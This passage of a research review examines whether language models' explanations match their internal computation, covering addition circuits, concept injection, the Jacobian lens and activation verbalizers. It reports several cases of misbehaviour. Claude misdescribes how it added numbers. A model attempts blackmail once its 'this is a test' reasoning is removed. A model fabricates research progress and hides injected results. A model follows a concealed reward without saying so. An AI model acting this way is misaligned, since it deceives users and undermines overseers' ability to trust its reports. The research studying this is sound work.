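The periods $T_1$ to $T_4$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and the matrix $C$ places the result among the model's activations. One can picture this as a ruler and four dials, one for each period. On the dial with ten marks, the hand points to 6 for 36 and to 9 for 59. Adding the two turns brings it to 15, which is 5 on this dial, so the sum ends in 5. On the dial with a hundred marks, the hand goes to 95, but the marks are only 3.6 degrees apart, compared with 36 degrees on the ten-mark dial, so a little noise could blur 95 into 94 or 96.

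To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on one sum and replaced the activation at the first number with the helix for a different number. This raised the score of the new sum's answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they copied in the real activation for that number. A polynomial fit raised it by only 3.09.

Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference in models can't explain their disagreement. The two accounts largely describe the same computation at different levels. A neuron that responds when the ten-mark dial is near 5 also follows the rule "the answer ends in 5". Kantamneni and Tegmark used the helix to predict the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons, and these predictions preserved roughly 75 per cent of the neurons' performance. Ameisen and colleagues find both coarse and precise rules in Claude 3.5 Haiku and regard their results as broadly in line with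 the bag of heuristics.

Researchers still disagree about whether one procedure organises the rules. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose such a procedure, but they could not isolate how the network combines the two helices, and they allow that their procedure may be one method among several. Nikankin and colleagues regard periodic features as only part of the mechanism. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate groups of neurons for each digit position and presents this as evidence of a structured process. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a general addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that also works on circular representations. Models do differ in some ways, however. A model that processes 59 as two separate digits, as Gemma 2 9B does, needs extra steps to combine them.

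There may be several true descriptions of how a model added two numbers, and a faithful self-explanation could use any of them, but none is complete. Nikankin and colleagues could assign 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to a rule on their list. They examined the other 288 or so by hand but could not clearly identify their patterns. Even the neurons they did assign fit their rules loosely, because the researchers required an overlap of only 0.6 between a neuron's strongest responses and the cases its rule covers. Addition is about as well understood as any computation in these models, yet some of its features have no good description.

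### What the mismatch shows

Claude's explanation had three parts: 6 and 9 make 15, carry the 1, and 3, 5 and 1 make 9. The first part resembles a step in the graph, where a feature for that pair of digits leads to a final 5. The graph contains nothing like the other two. Anthropic's researchers also traced the answer 95 in the conversation where they asked for the explanation. They found the same features as before, so the model had not switched to the school method there.

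The explanation fully justifies the answer, because anyone can use it to confirm that 95 is correct, but it mostly doesn't describe how the model got there. Anthropic suggests that the mismatch arises because a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but learns to do arithmetic "in its head" with no such example to follow.

A lack of words can't be what went wrong. "I estimated that the sum was a little over 90 and worked out separately that it ends in 5" is short, uses familiar concepts and agrees with the trace. The case therefore belongs with the familiar concepts that fail to reach a model's report. (The English is still a summary. Ameisen and colleagues plot how strongly each feature responds to all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and a label such as "near 57" leaves out most of that plot.)

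"How did you get that?" could be a request for a method the listener can follow. A teacher who knows by heart that 7 × 8 is 56 might still answer a pupil's question by giving such a method. The published example used only one wording, so it can't show whether the model had no access to its own method or was answering a different question. The form of the question seemed to matter in the experiments with planted rules, so it is reasonable to expect some effect here too.

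To find out, researchers could ask which intermediate results the model had before it answered, or offer it a choice between carrying and estimating, and repeat this over many sums. They would also need a control. Anthropic published the case in March 2025, and a newer model may have read about it in training. Such a model could correctly describe the two paths without any access to its own computation, so the test should include models known to add in other ways. (Experiments on which internal states a model can report look for arithmetic steps more directly.)

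Whatever the outcome, the explanation would mislead a user who took it literally, because "I carried the 1" is a statement about what the model did. A model that meant to teach the method could instead write "You can check this by carrying the 1."

Traces sometimes support what a model writes. When Claude worked on a problem that required the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched features for the square root of 64. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but Anthropic found no evidence that it had. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that led to the hinted number. The researchers also asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and found features for Texas on the way to "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the answer became "Sacramento",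 so an explanation of "Austin" that mentioned Texas would have been faithful.

### Comparing thousands of explanations

Anthropic estimates that a circuit takes a few hours of human effort to understand, even for a prompt of tens of words. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, automate a narrower comparison. One of their tasks uses questions like the one about Dallas, which require an intermediate answer. For example, a model might have to give the home country of the director of the film *Persona*. The procedure is as follows:

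1. The model answers "Sweden" and explains its answer.
2. A second model, Qwen3-32B, extracts the intermediate answer from the explanation, in this case "Ingmar Bergman".
3. A method called Patchscopes takes activations from the part of the original run where the intermediate answer should appear, inserts them into a new prompt, and has the model describe them in words. (Researchers have since trained models specifically for this kind of translation.)
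4. If "Ingmar Bergman" appears in at least one description, the explanation counts as faithful.

Bhan and colleagues tested three Gemma 2 models and Mistral 7B on questions built from Wikidata. These are the results for questions that the models answered correctly:

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Explanation names the right intermediate answer | Right intermediate answer found in activations | Explanation counted as faithful |
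|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 7.1% | 58.0% | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.6% | 74.0% | 58.5% | 60.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 22.3% | 77.8% | 64.9% | 68.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.2% | 70.2% | 52.9% | 51.1% |

Explanations were usually more faithful when the answer was right, except in the smallest model, where faithfulness was 57.6 per cent for wrong answers. Bhan and colleagues write that models sometimes have the right intermediate answer internally but leave it out of the explanation, and that this gap shrinks as models grow. In their averages, however, every model's explanations named the right person more often than the method found that person in the model's activations. Among the Gemma models, this difference was 9.7, 15.5 and 12.9 points, so it did not decline steadily as the models grew.

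This gap has two possible causes. The model may have linked *Persona* directly to Sweden and named Bergman only because the explanation needed a director, in which case the stated reason played no part in the answer. Or the activations may have represented Bergman, but Patchscopes failed to describe him. The score counts both cases as unfaithful. It can also count an unfaithful explanation as faithful, because finding Bergman in the activations doesn't prove that the model used him to reach "Sweden".

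For classification, Bhan and colleagues use an intervention, which addresses this last problem. They start from a list of named concepts. For each concept, they take the average activation for texts that have it and subtract the average for texts that don't. They then remove increasing amounts of the resulting direction $\vec{c}_\ell$ while the model processes a text:

$$h^{\ell}\leftarrow h^{\ell}-\lambda\,\vec{c}_{\ell},\qquad 0\le\lambda\le 1$$

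A concept counts as important if the probability of the model's label depends reliably on $\lambda$. The faithfulness score is the share of concepts in the explanation that are important, so an explanation with four concepts, three of them important, scores 0.75.

For correct labels on news articles, average scores were 54.6 per cent for Gemma 2 2B, 96.0 for 9B and 74.0 for 27B. On legal clauses, the three models scored between 53.0 and 58.9, while Mistral 7B reached 94.8. Size made no consistent difference. Bhan and colleagues looked for a direction in the activations that separates faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. Adding it to the Gemma models' activations as they wrote explanations for the two-step questions made 8.7 to 11.1 per cent of the unfaithful ones faithful by this measure. But in the 27-billion-parameter model, the directions for two-step questions and legal clauses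 partly opposed each other, with a similarity of −0.37, which makes a single, general faithfulness feature less likely.

### The internal side has to be described first

In the moderation example, such a score can fail to penalize an explanation for leaving out the unnamed feature $u$. Suppose the model explains its flag on the strong comment by citing only the insult. Removing the insult direction lowers the comment's score, so the insult counts as important and the explanation is rated fully faithful, even though the model would still flag the comment without that direction.

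The explanation "because of the sarcastic tone" could also pass, since the direction for sarcasm could be mixed with $u$, as it could be in TCAV. Removing the sarcasm direction would then lower the score and seem to confirm a false explanation.

Both mistakes arise because researchers have to turn the model's internal state into words or named features before they can compare it with an explanation. Bhan and colleagues consider only concepts that are on their list and that they can detect in the activations. Attribution graphs don't start from such a list, but someone has to label their features afterwards. The OpenAI researchers who automated this labelling warned, as Šekrst and Geld note, that their test can't distinguish what a feature does from something that merely accompanies it, because it checks how well a label predicts when the feature is active. A feature like $u$ might get a misleading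 label such as "sarcasm", or the substitute might fail to capture it. In that case it would be part of the graph's error nodes, which represent whatever the substitute missed and have no incoming arrows to show where it came from.

Another family of methods avoids labels by comparing where in the network the answer and the explanation come from. Bhan and colleagues describe this as attribution agreement. One version uses activation patching, which copies activations between runs as an interchange intervention does. They cite a 2025 study by Yeo and colleagues as work of this kind. For the moderation model, a researcher could copy activations from a harmless comment into the run on an abusive one, one place at a time, and record how far the probabilities of the label and of the explanation's words fall at each place. If the label's probability falls by 0.4, 0.1 and 0 at three places and the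 explanation's by 0.3, 0.1 and 0, the correlation between the two sets of drops is close to 1. If the explanation's probability falls by 0, 0.1 and 0.4 instead, the correlation is strongly negative.

This test doesn't require a name for $u$, and it could show that an explanation draws on the same part of the network as the label. But Bhan and colleagues object that it doesn't account for what the activations represent. The explanations "because of the sarcastic tone" and "because of something I cannot name" could both depend on the place where $u$ occurs. Both would then score well, although only one is true.

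## Which internal states a language model can report

Researchers can place a state with a known meaning inside a model and ask it to report its internal state, rather than trace how it reached an answer. If the report changes with the inserted state, some causal path connects them.

### Injecting a concept

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tried this on nine Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To find a pattern for "dust", he gave a model the prompt "Tell me about dust" and recorded the activation just before its reply. He then subtracted the average activation for the same prompt with other words in place of "dust". The result, called a concept vector, roughly represents what sets dust apart from other topics.

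Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it and asked whether it detected one. While the model answered, he added the concept vector to its activations at one layer. A trial counted as a success only if the model stayed coherent, said it noticed a thought before naming the concept, and named the right concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the released models never claimed to detect a thought.

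He sets four criteria for calling such a report introspective:

- **Accuracy.** The description of the internal state is correct.
- **Grounding.** The description depends causally on the state, so it would change if the state did. A model that calls itself a transformer because training taught it to is accurate but not grounded.
- **Internality.** The state influences the description inside the model, and not through text the model has already written. A model that notices it keeps writing about dust, and infers that something is wrong, fails this test.
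- **Metacognitive representation.** The model registers internally that it is in the state before or while it reports it. A model with an impulse to write "love" might complete the sentence "I am thinking about" with that word and have registered nothing.

Lindsey has only indirect evidence for the last criterion. A vector for dust should make the word "dust" more likely, but there is no obvious reason why it should make the model answer "yes" when asked whether it detects a thought. The vectors also did not make the model answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

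Most trials failed. In one, the model was clearly influenced by the vector for "ocean" but wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Successful reports also contained details that nobody could verify, such as a claim that the thought felt "overly intense".

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking for a reason. He inserted the word "bread" into Claude's reply where it made no sense. When asked about the word, Claude called it an accident. But if he also injected the vector for "bread" into the activations before that word, Claude accepted it as intentional. So the model's account of its own output depended partly on its earlier activations. Claude's claim to have intended the word was still false, since Lindsey had written it himself. Inserting the word was like swapping the photograph in Johansson's experiments, and injecting the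 vector was like also altering the record of the choice.

### Finding the words an activation favours

Concept injection tests one artificial state at a time. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) looks for the states that Claude models are ready to put into words during ordinary processing. Its tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation makes a model more likely to write, immediately or later in the text.

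A small change to one entry of an activation changes the entries at the last layer, both at the same position and at later ones. The Jacobian is a table of the rates at which this happens. If raising one entry by 0.01 raises an entry at the last layer by 0.02, for example, the rate for that pair is 2. Gurnee and colleagues average these tables over many positions and 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

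Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\mathrm{final},t'}$ is the activation at the last layer and position $t'$. The averaged table then takes the place of all the layers after $\ell$:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The model itself uses the matrix $W_U$ to turn its last activation into a score for each token. "Norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of tokens.

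Averaging over many prompts separates what an activation generally makes the model likely to say from its effect in one context. Take the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". A representation of a spider promotes "8" here, but over a thousand varied prompts it mostly promotes "spider". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6, so an explanation that mentioned a spider would have been faithful.

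Each token has its own direction in the activations, which Gurnee and colleagues call a J-lens vector. There are more tokens than entries in an activation, so a combination of enough vectors could produce any activation. They therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that are weighted sums of only a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. Any activation then splits into a J-space part, which is the nearest point in that set, and a remainder. The J-space part accounts for at most a tenth of the variance in the activations.

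The lens works best in the middle of the network. Its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and it mainly shows the next word in the last few.

### How much of a concept reaches the report

In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model wrote that word. The researchers then swapped the activation's coordinates along the J-lens vectors for soccer and rugby, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. For example, coordinates of 3 and 0.5 would become 0.5 and 3. After the swap, the model answered "Rugby".

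The researchers tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. They built concept vectors much as Lindsey had and split each one into the part in the J-space and the rest. The J-space part held a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of a vector's variance. They then repeated the swaps with each part, scaled to the same size, and counted how often the new concept entered the model's five most likely answers.

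| What the researchers swapped | New concept among the five likeliest answers |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |

Even the 5 per cent seems to have passed through the J-space, because it fell to zero when the researchers held the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values.

Some of this contrast is expected, because the lens selects directions by their average effect on words, which should leave a remainder with less effect. Swaps of unspoken steps, like the spider, are more informative, because the definition of the lens doesn't guarantee that its direction for "spider" will control an answer about legs. Across 90 such questions, swapping the J-space part of the intermediate concept changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent, or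 6 per cent when the J-space coordinates were held fixed.

The lens also picks up steps in arithmetic. As Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down, 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42, and finally 49. The example shows the result of each operation, but not what happens within a single addition, which is what Claude's false account of carrying the 1 described. Swaps worked poorly for small numbers. The model may compute with them outside the J-space, or its working representation of them may not line up with the number tokens.

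Researchers can use the same method to test a reason that a model asserts. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 manages a company's email and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71 per cent of them it wrote that the situation was a test. The researchers then removed 28 J-lens directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". Mentions of a test fell to 3 per cent, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. So "this is a test" seems to have been an operative reason, but in most runs the model still declined without it, citing ethical principles. (Removing that many directions might also have disturbed the model in other ways.)

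### A Spanish passage and a line of 46 characters

The J-space affects some of a model's outputs much more than others. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a short Spanish passage that never named its language, and several tasks. They then swapped the J-lens vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French" at the positions of the question.

| Task | Output without the swap | Output with the swap |
|---|---|---|
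| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language (with a French sentence inserted) | Yes | Yes |

With the swap, the model reports that the passage is in French but continues it in Spanish. Across eight passages, the swap changed the model's answers about the language on essentially every trial but hardly affected its continuations or its detection of the inserted sentence. The lens showed the language's name about equally often in all the tasks. A state can therefore be present and available to report without driving what the model does.

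The swap was not applied at the passage's own positions, so the model may have continued in Spanish by using the J-space content there. A similar experiment on line length is less open to this objection because it applied the swap at every position. The model read a passage broken into lines of similar length and either continued it or answered a question about it, while the researchers swapped numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties.

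| Task | Numbers shown by the lens | Output without the swap | Output with the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | Breaks the line at about the right place | Breaks it at the same place |
| State the line length | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the line length | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

The main evidence from the continuation task is that the lens shows no numbers. The model must be tracking the length somehow, because it breaks the lines correctly, but the number enters the J-space only when the model needs it to answer a question. This pattern held over 11 passages. The swap also failed to move the line break in the continuation task, but this adds little because the swap had almost nothing to act on.

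The same thing happens with grammar. Claude correctly continued one sentence with an adjective, "unacceptable", while the lens did not show the word "adjective". When the researchers asked what part of speech would come next, the lens showed words for "adjective" at three positions in the same sentence.

A concept can have an ordinary name and still lie outside the J-space, the reportable part of the model. Line length and parts of speech, for example, are absent from it until someone asks about them.

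### True reports with a separate source

Without the swap, Claude continues the passage in Spanish and, if asked, reports that the passage is in Spanish. The report seems to come from a state that the continuation doesn't depend on. It is still accurate because that state and the one that drives the continuation both come from the same Spanish text.

An explanation of this kind can still be faithful. "I continued in Spanish because the passage is in Spanish" correctly describes how the model produced the continuation, even if the explanation came from a different internal state than the continuation did. It would fail Lindsey's grounding criterion as a description of the particular state behind the continuation, because changing the other state is enough to change the explanation.

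The lack of grounding affects whether anyone should trust the next explanation. In the moderation model, one state might supply the explanation "because it insults another user" while a separate state drives the label. The two states can agree because both respond to the same comment, but if one fails, the other won't reveal it. Users are more likely to query labels that look wrong, and the states may well disagree on those labels. Suppose the states agree about 95 of 100 comments. If users query ten labels, including the five on which the states disagree, half of the explanations they receive will be false.

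A shared source also can't make the report accurate for the unnamed feature $u$. In the Spanish case, both states carry the same property, the passage's language. But if the label depends on $u$ and the J-space holds "insult" or "sarcasm", the two states carry different properties of the same comment, and the report will describe the wrong one.

A language model may often classify text, for example as "abusive", with little use of the internal states it is best able to report. Gurnee and colleagues tested Claude on 14 tasks while removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. Claude's accuracy hardly changed when it classified sentiment or judged whether a sentence was grammatical, but fell to near zero on questions that needed an unspoken intermediate answer. The exception weakens this evidence somewhat, because it left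 the vectors for the likely labels in place.

Developers could try to make a model's judgements depend more on what it can report. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to explain which ethical principles applied to a task when interrupted and asked to reflect. They then gave the model similar tasks without interrupting it. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on tasks where an agent had invented a software bug. Removing the J-lens directions for words such as "ethical" and "honestly" raised the score to 0.22, so the behaviour had come to depend on the concepts in the reflections. On a second set of tasks, the same kind of removal undid only part of the improvement. The training changes the judgement to fit the explanation. The experiment measured honesty but did not test whether the model's explanations became more faithful.

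A model can also leave a concept in the J-space unmentioned. In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for news about interpretability research and received fabricated results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. As the model read the results, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". Its reply left the results out and described research progress that it had made up. The model did not explain why it left the results out, although it had words for the reason.

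### What the lens leaves out

The Jacobian lens can only name concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection" appears as two words, and the reader has to realise that they belong together. Gurnee and colleagues expect some abstract concepts to spread over many tokens and become hard to recognise, even if the model represents each concept as a single direction. They have tried extending the lens to phrases, but they think their current methods could be improved.

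The lens also lists concepts without showing how they relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" might appear together whether the model is working out how many legs a spider has or comparing a spider with an octopus. The researchers say the lens gives an approximate and incomplete picture of what the model can report. They can't predict which tasks will depend on the J-space.

At some positions, the top words make no sense to a human reader. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these are noise, concepts without a single-token name, or meaningful content that people fail to recognise. A feature such as $u$ could produce a list like this, or a readable but misleading one if it happened to make the model slightly more likely to write "sarcastic" and "rude".

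The main experiments used Anthropic's models, whose weights are not public. Outsiders can look at examples of lens output for open models on the website Neuronpedia, but they would have to repeat the swaps to confirm the claims about what causes a report.

### Noticing a change without knowing what changed

Researchers outside Anthropic have repeated concept injection on open models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could detect an injection even when they couldn't reliably identify the concept. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". The models also needed fewer tokens to detect an injection than to name the concept correctly, and they gave wrong names sooner than correct ones.

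If explanations worked this way, a model could honestly give little more than the moderation model's "something I cannot name", and a guess such as "apple" would make a true explanation false.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters was somewhat better at identifying injected concepts. They injected concepts into an earlier part of the conversation and asked about them later. By default, the model detected only 0.3 per cent of injections. When given a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it detected 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

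The document also made the answers more informative about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected, raising the mutual information from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would require $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits, so the answers provided about a third of the information needed.

Another objection is that a model may detect only that something is odd. In Lindsey's design, only the trials with an injection are unusual, so the design can't distinguish detecting altered activations from detecting something unusual. Singh and colleagues separated the two by adding a condition in which they left the activations alone and tried to influence the model through the prompt, with lines such as "You are obsessed with X."

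Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and a fair number of detections when they could answer only "injection" or "nothing". But they also often labelled the obsessive prompts as injections. When the researchers added "the prompt" as a third option, the models still failed to distinguish injections from obsessive prompts. Gemma 3 27B also reproduced much of Lindsey's result but failed the three-option test, and Qwen2.5 72B almost never reported an intervention. Lindsey's Claude models may differ, but nobody outside Anthropic can inject concepts into them to check.

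Singh and colleagues conclude that these reports don't establish second-order computation, in which the model represents facts about its own states. A simple rule could output "my activations were altered" whenever an activation grew unusually large, and it would often be right without representing such facts. A report can be faithful without second-order computation, just as it can be without privileged access. It is a more direct problem when a model attributes the effect of a prompt to a change in its activations, because that is a false explanation of its own behaviour.

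### Labels drawn from a direction without a meaning

Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues that comes close to testing whether a model can report a feature that has no name. Ji-An's team took sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" and labelled each by how strongly the model's own activations pointed in a chosen direction. They showed the model some labelled sentences and asked it to label new ones. Success seemed to mean that the model had access to its activations.

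But many of the directions matched features of the text, such as whether the sentence described wrongdoing, so a model could learn them from the examples without reading its activations. For another set of directions, Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers given only the input's word representations did at least as well as the model.

They then shuffled the ethical labels before using them to find a direction, which removed the connection with meaning. The new direction was still a definite property of the activations, and the model could in principle have predicted it perfectly, but the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have achieved by always giving the more common label. Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and a small Qwen model gave similar results.

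This is some of the most direct evidence that models have trouble reporting a property of their own activations that has no name. However, an arbitrarily chosen direction may not affect anything the model does, whereas $u$ drives the moderation model's labels. The task also asked models to predict labels, so it would not show whether a model could describe a direction it did use.

### Signals that don't reach the answer

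In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) tested eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. While a model worked on ordinary benchmark questions, he altered part of its computation, for example by scaling or zeroing an activation, and asked the model whether anything had changed. He compared the answers with those from sham runs, in which he altered nothing. The design also called for random alterations that disrupted the model about as much, and for a second copy of the model that saw only the visible text.

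In 11,216 paired trials, the AUC for telling real alterations from shams was 0.5007, no better than guessing. The activations still contained the information. In the two models Ferrara examined most closely, a linear probe detected the alteration with 95.8 and 75.0 per cent accuracy. He also trained a version of one model to report such changes. When tested on directions it had not seen in training, it correctly classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 shams.

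A signal missing from a model's answer can also show up elsewhere. One Qwen model always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but it stated lower confidence in runs with a real alteration, which distinguished them from the other runs with an AUC of 0.647. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues similarly found clear signs of detection inside their model that weakened in the final layers, while the model's text denied the injection. Ferrara's result is therefore good evidence against taking such denials at face value. It is weaker evidence that no prompt could get these models to report the change, because a different question might draw out what the constant answer doesn't show.

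Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, got much better results from models of similar size with a narrower question. They showed a model ten labelled tokens and either injected a concept at one of them or did nothing. The model had to give the label of the affected token or answer "none". The researchers scored only the first token of its answer, so the model couldn't use anything it had already written as a clue. These are averages over six ways of labelling the positions:

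| Model | Right position after an injection | Right answer ("none") without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

Guessing among the positions would be right 10 per cent of the time. When the researchers injected random directions of the same size, the models were right less often than that, so the size of the change doesn't explain the successes. But the researchers had kept only the 300 concepts that worked best in earlier trials, and they tested whether the models could locate the change, not whether they could identify its meaning.

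Zou and colleagues then looked for the responsible attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention component. They found two groups:

- A set of 32 "gate" heads in the middle layers affects whether the model reports a change at all. Restoring these heads to their normal outputs suppressed reports, even when the rest of the route carried the right position.
- One or two "router" heads in a later layer help to select the position. When the researchers gave the gate heads the outputs from an injection at one position and the router heads those from another, the models named the router's position in 38 to 40 per cent of trials and the gate's in 3 to 5 per cent.

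The researchers also compared concepts that the models located well with concepts they located poorly. In the gate heads, the main change a concept made to what attention reads was only 8 to 22 per cent larger for the well-located concepts, but the heads' response to that change was 20 to 80 per cent stronger, mostly because their queries lined up better with it. So a state can be strong inside the model and still go unreported because the heads that feed the report don't read it well. The same could happen to a feature like $u$, however much it contributed to the label.

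### A question can change the state it asks about

People usually ask a model for a reason after it has made the judgement, and the question changes the model's activations. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, measured this effect for ratings of four states, such as how happy or interested a model is. They trained probes for these states in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and followed each model through 100 conversations. After every reply, they asked the model to rate its state from 0 to 9 in a separate branch of the conversation.

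The question moved the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the start of an ordinary reply. A question about the length of the previous reply moved it just as far, so the effect doesn't depend on asking about feelings. The ratings were only weakly related to the state before the question. Where that relationship was reliable, the earlier state explained on average 2.0 per cent of the variation in ratings, compared with 13.6 per cent for the state after the question.

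Steering the models along the probes' directions changed the ratings as expected in 25 of 32 cases, so the ratings depend on the activations. But the ratings were not very specific, since a rating followed the probe for its own state more closely than any of the other three probes in only 9 of the 32 cases.

A model asked why it flagged a comment may report a state that the question itself produced. But the question doesn't change the activations at the comment's token positions, so the model could still retrieve the relevant state from them. Zou's router heads retrieve a position in roughly this way, and Claude's changing account of the word "bread" suggests that models can sometimes retrieve content too.

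## Systems trained to translate activations into text

A verbalizer is a model trained to turn activations into text. It may be able to read a state that influences another model's judgement but never reaches that model's answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained verbalizers for three Claude models without labels for what any activation meant. A description could therefore mention something that no researcher had thought to look for.

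### From an activation to text and back

An autoencoder converts its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from the code. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the input is an activation and the code is English text. Training works as follows:

1. The model processes some text, and the researchers copy its activation $h$ at one layer and position, scaled to a length of 1.
2. The verbalizer, a copy of the model, receives a prompt that asks it to describe a vector. The activation takes the place of the numbers for one token in that prompt. The verbalizer writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
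3. The reconstructor, another copy that ends at the layer $h$ came from, reads only the description and produces an estimate $\hat h$.
4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared distance between $h$ and $\hat h$. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to smaller errors.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

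$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives a mean squared error of 0.50 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective does not require the text to make sense to a person. A verbalizer that starts as a plain copy of the model writes nonsense, because it was not trained on inputs with a late-layer activation in place of a token. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the FVE rose, so the reconstructor could use text that no person could read.

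The researchers therefore gave both copies a warm start. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and write what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from activations and the reconstructor to do the reverse, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During the reinforcement learning that followed, a penalty kept the verbalizer's wording close to what it had been after the warm start. The verbalizer thus learned to describe internal states by imitating another model's guesses about them, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

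### Changing a rabbit to a mouse

A description can be tested by editing it and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Claude Opus 4.6 received the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit several times. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the activation at the line break:

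$$h \leftarrow h+\alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\hat h_{\mathrm{edit}}-\hat h_{\mathrm{orig}}}{\|\hat h_{\mathrm{edit}}-\hat h_{\mathrm{orig}}\|}$$

$\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. When it was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the intervention succeeded only about half the time. Some of the other lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6.

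Adding a vector built from the word "mouse" might make the model more likely to write "mouse", whatever it had planned. A second experiment is less open to this objection. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the description of the activation at one token of the formula so that it described a penalty for even numbers, then added the resulting difference vector to the activation at that token. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector. Claude therefore seems to have acted on the reward without saying so. However, the behaviour was sensitive to small changes in the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

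### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can let the reconstructor find the right activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. They imagine a description that says a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to identify the state from the first claim alone. If so, replacing the second with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would hardly change the score. When a claim about what the state does improves the score, it does so by moving the estimate closer to the activation, whether or not the claim is true.

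A description of the moderation model's activation might read "a comment that insults another user, which the model is flagging for its sarcastic tone". The mention of an insult could be enough to rebuild most of the activation, so a high FVE would not be evidence that sarcasm contributed to the flag. Pierucci and colleagues draw a similar distinction between designating a representation and interpreting it, but here the designation is itself an English sentence, so a reader can easily mistake it for an interpretation.

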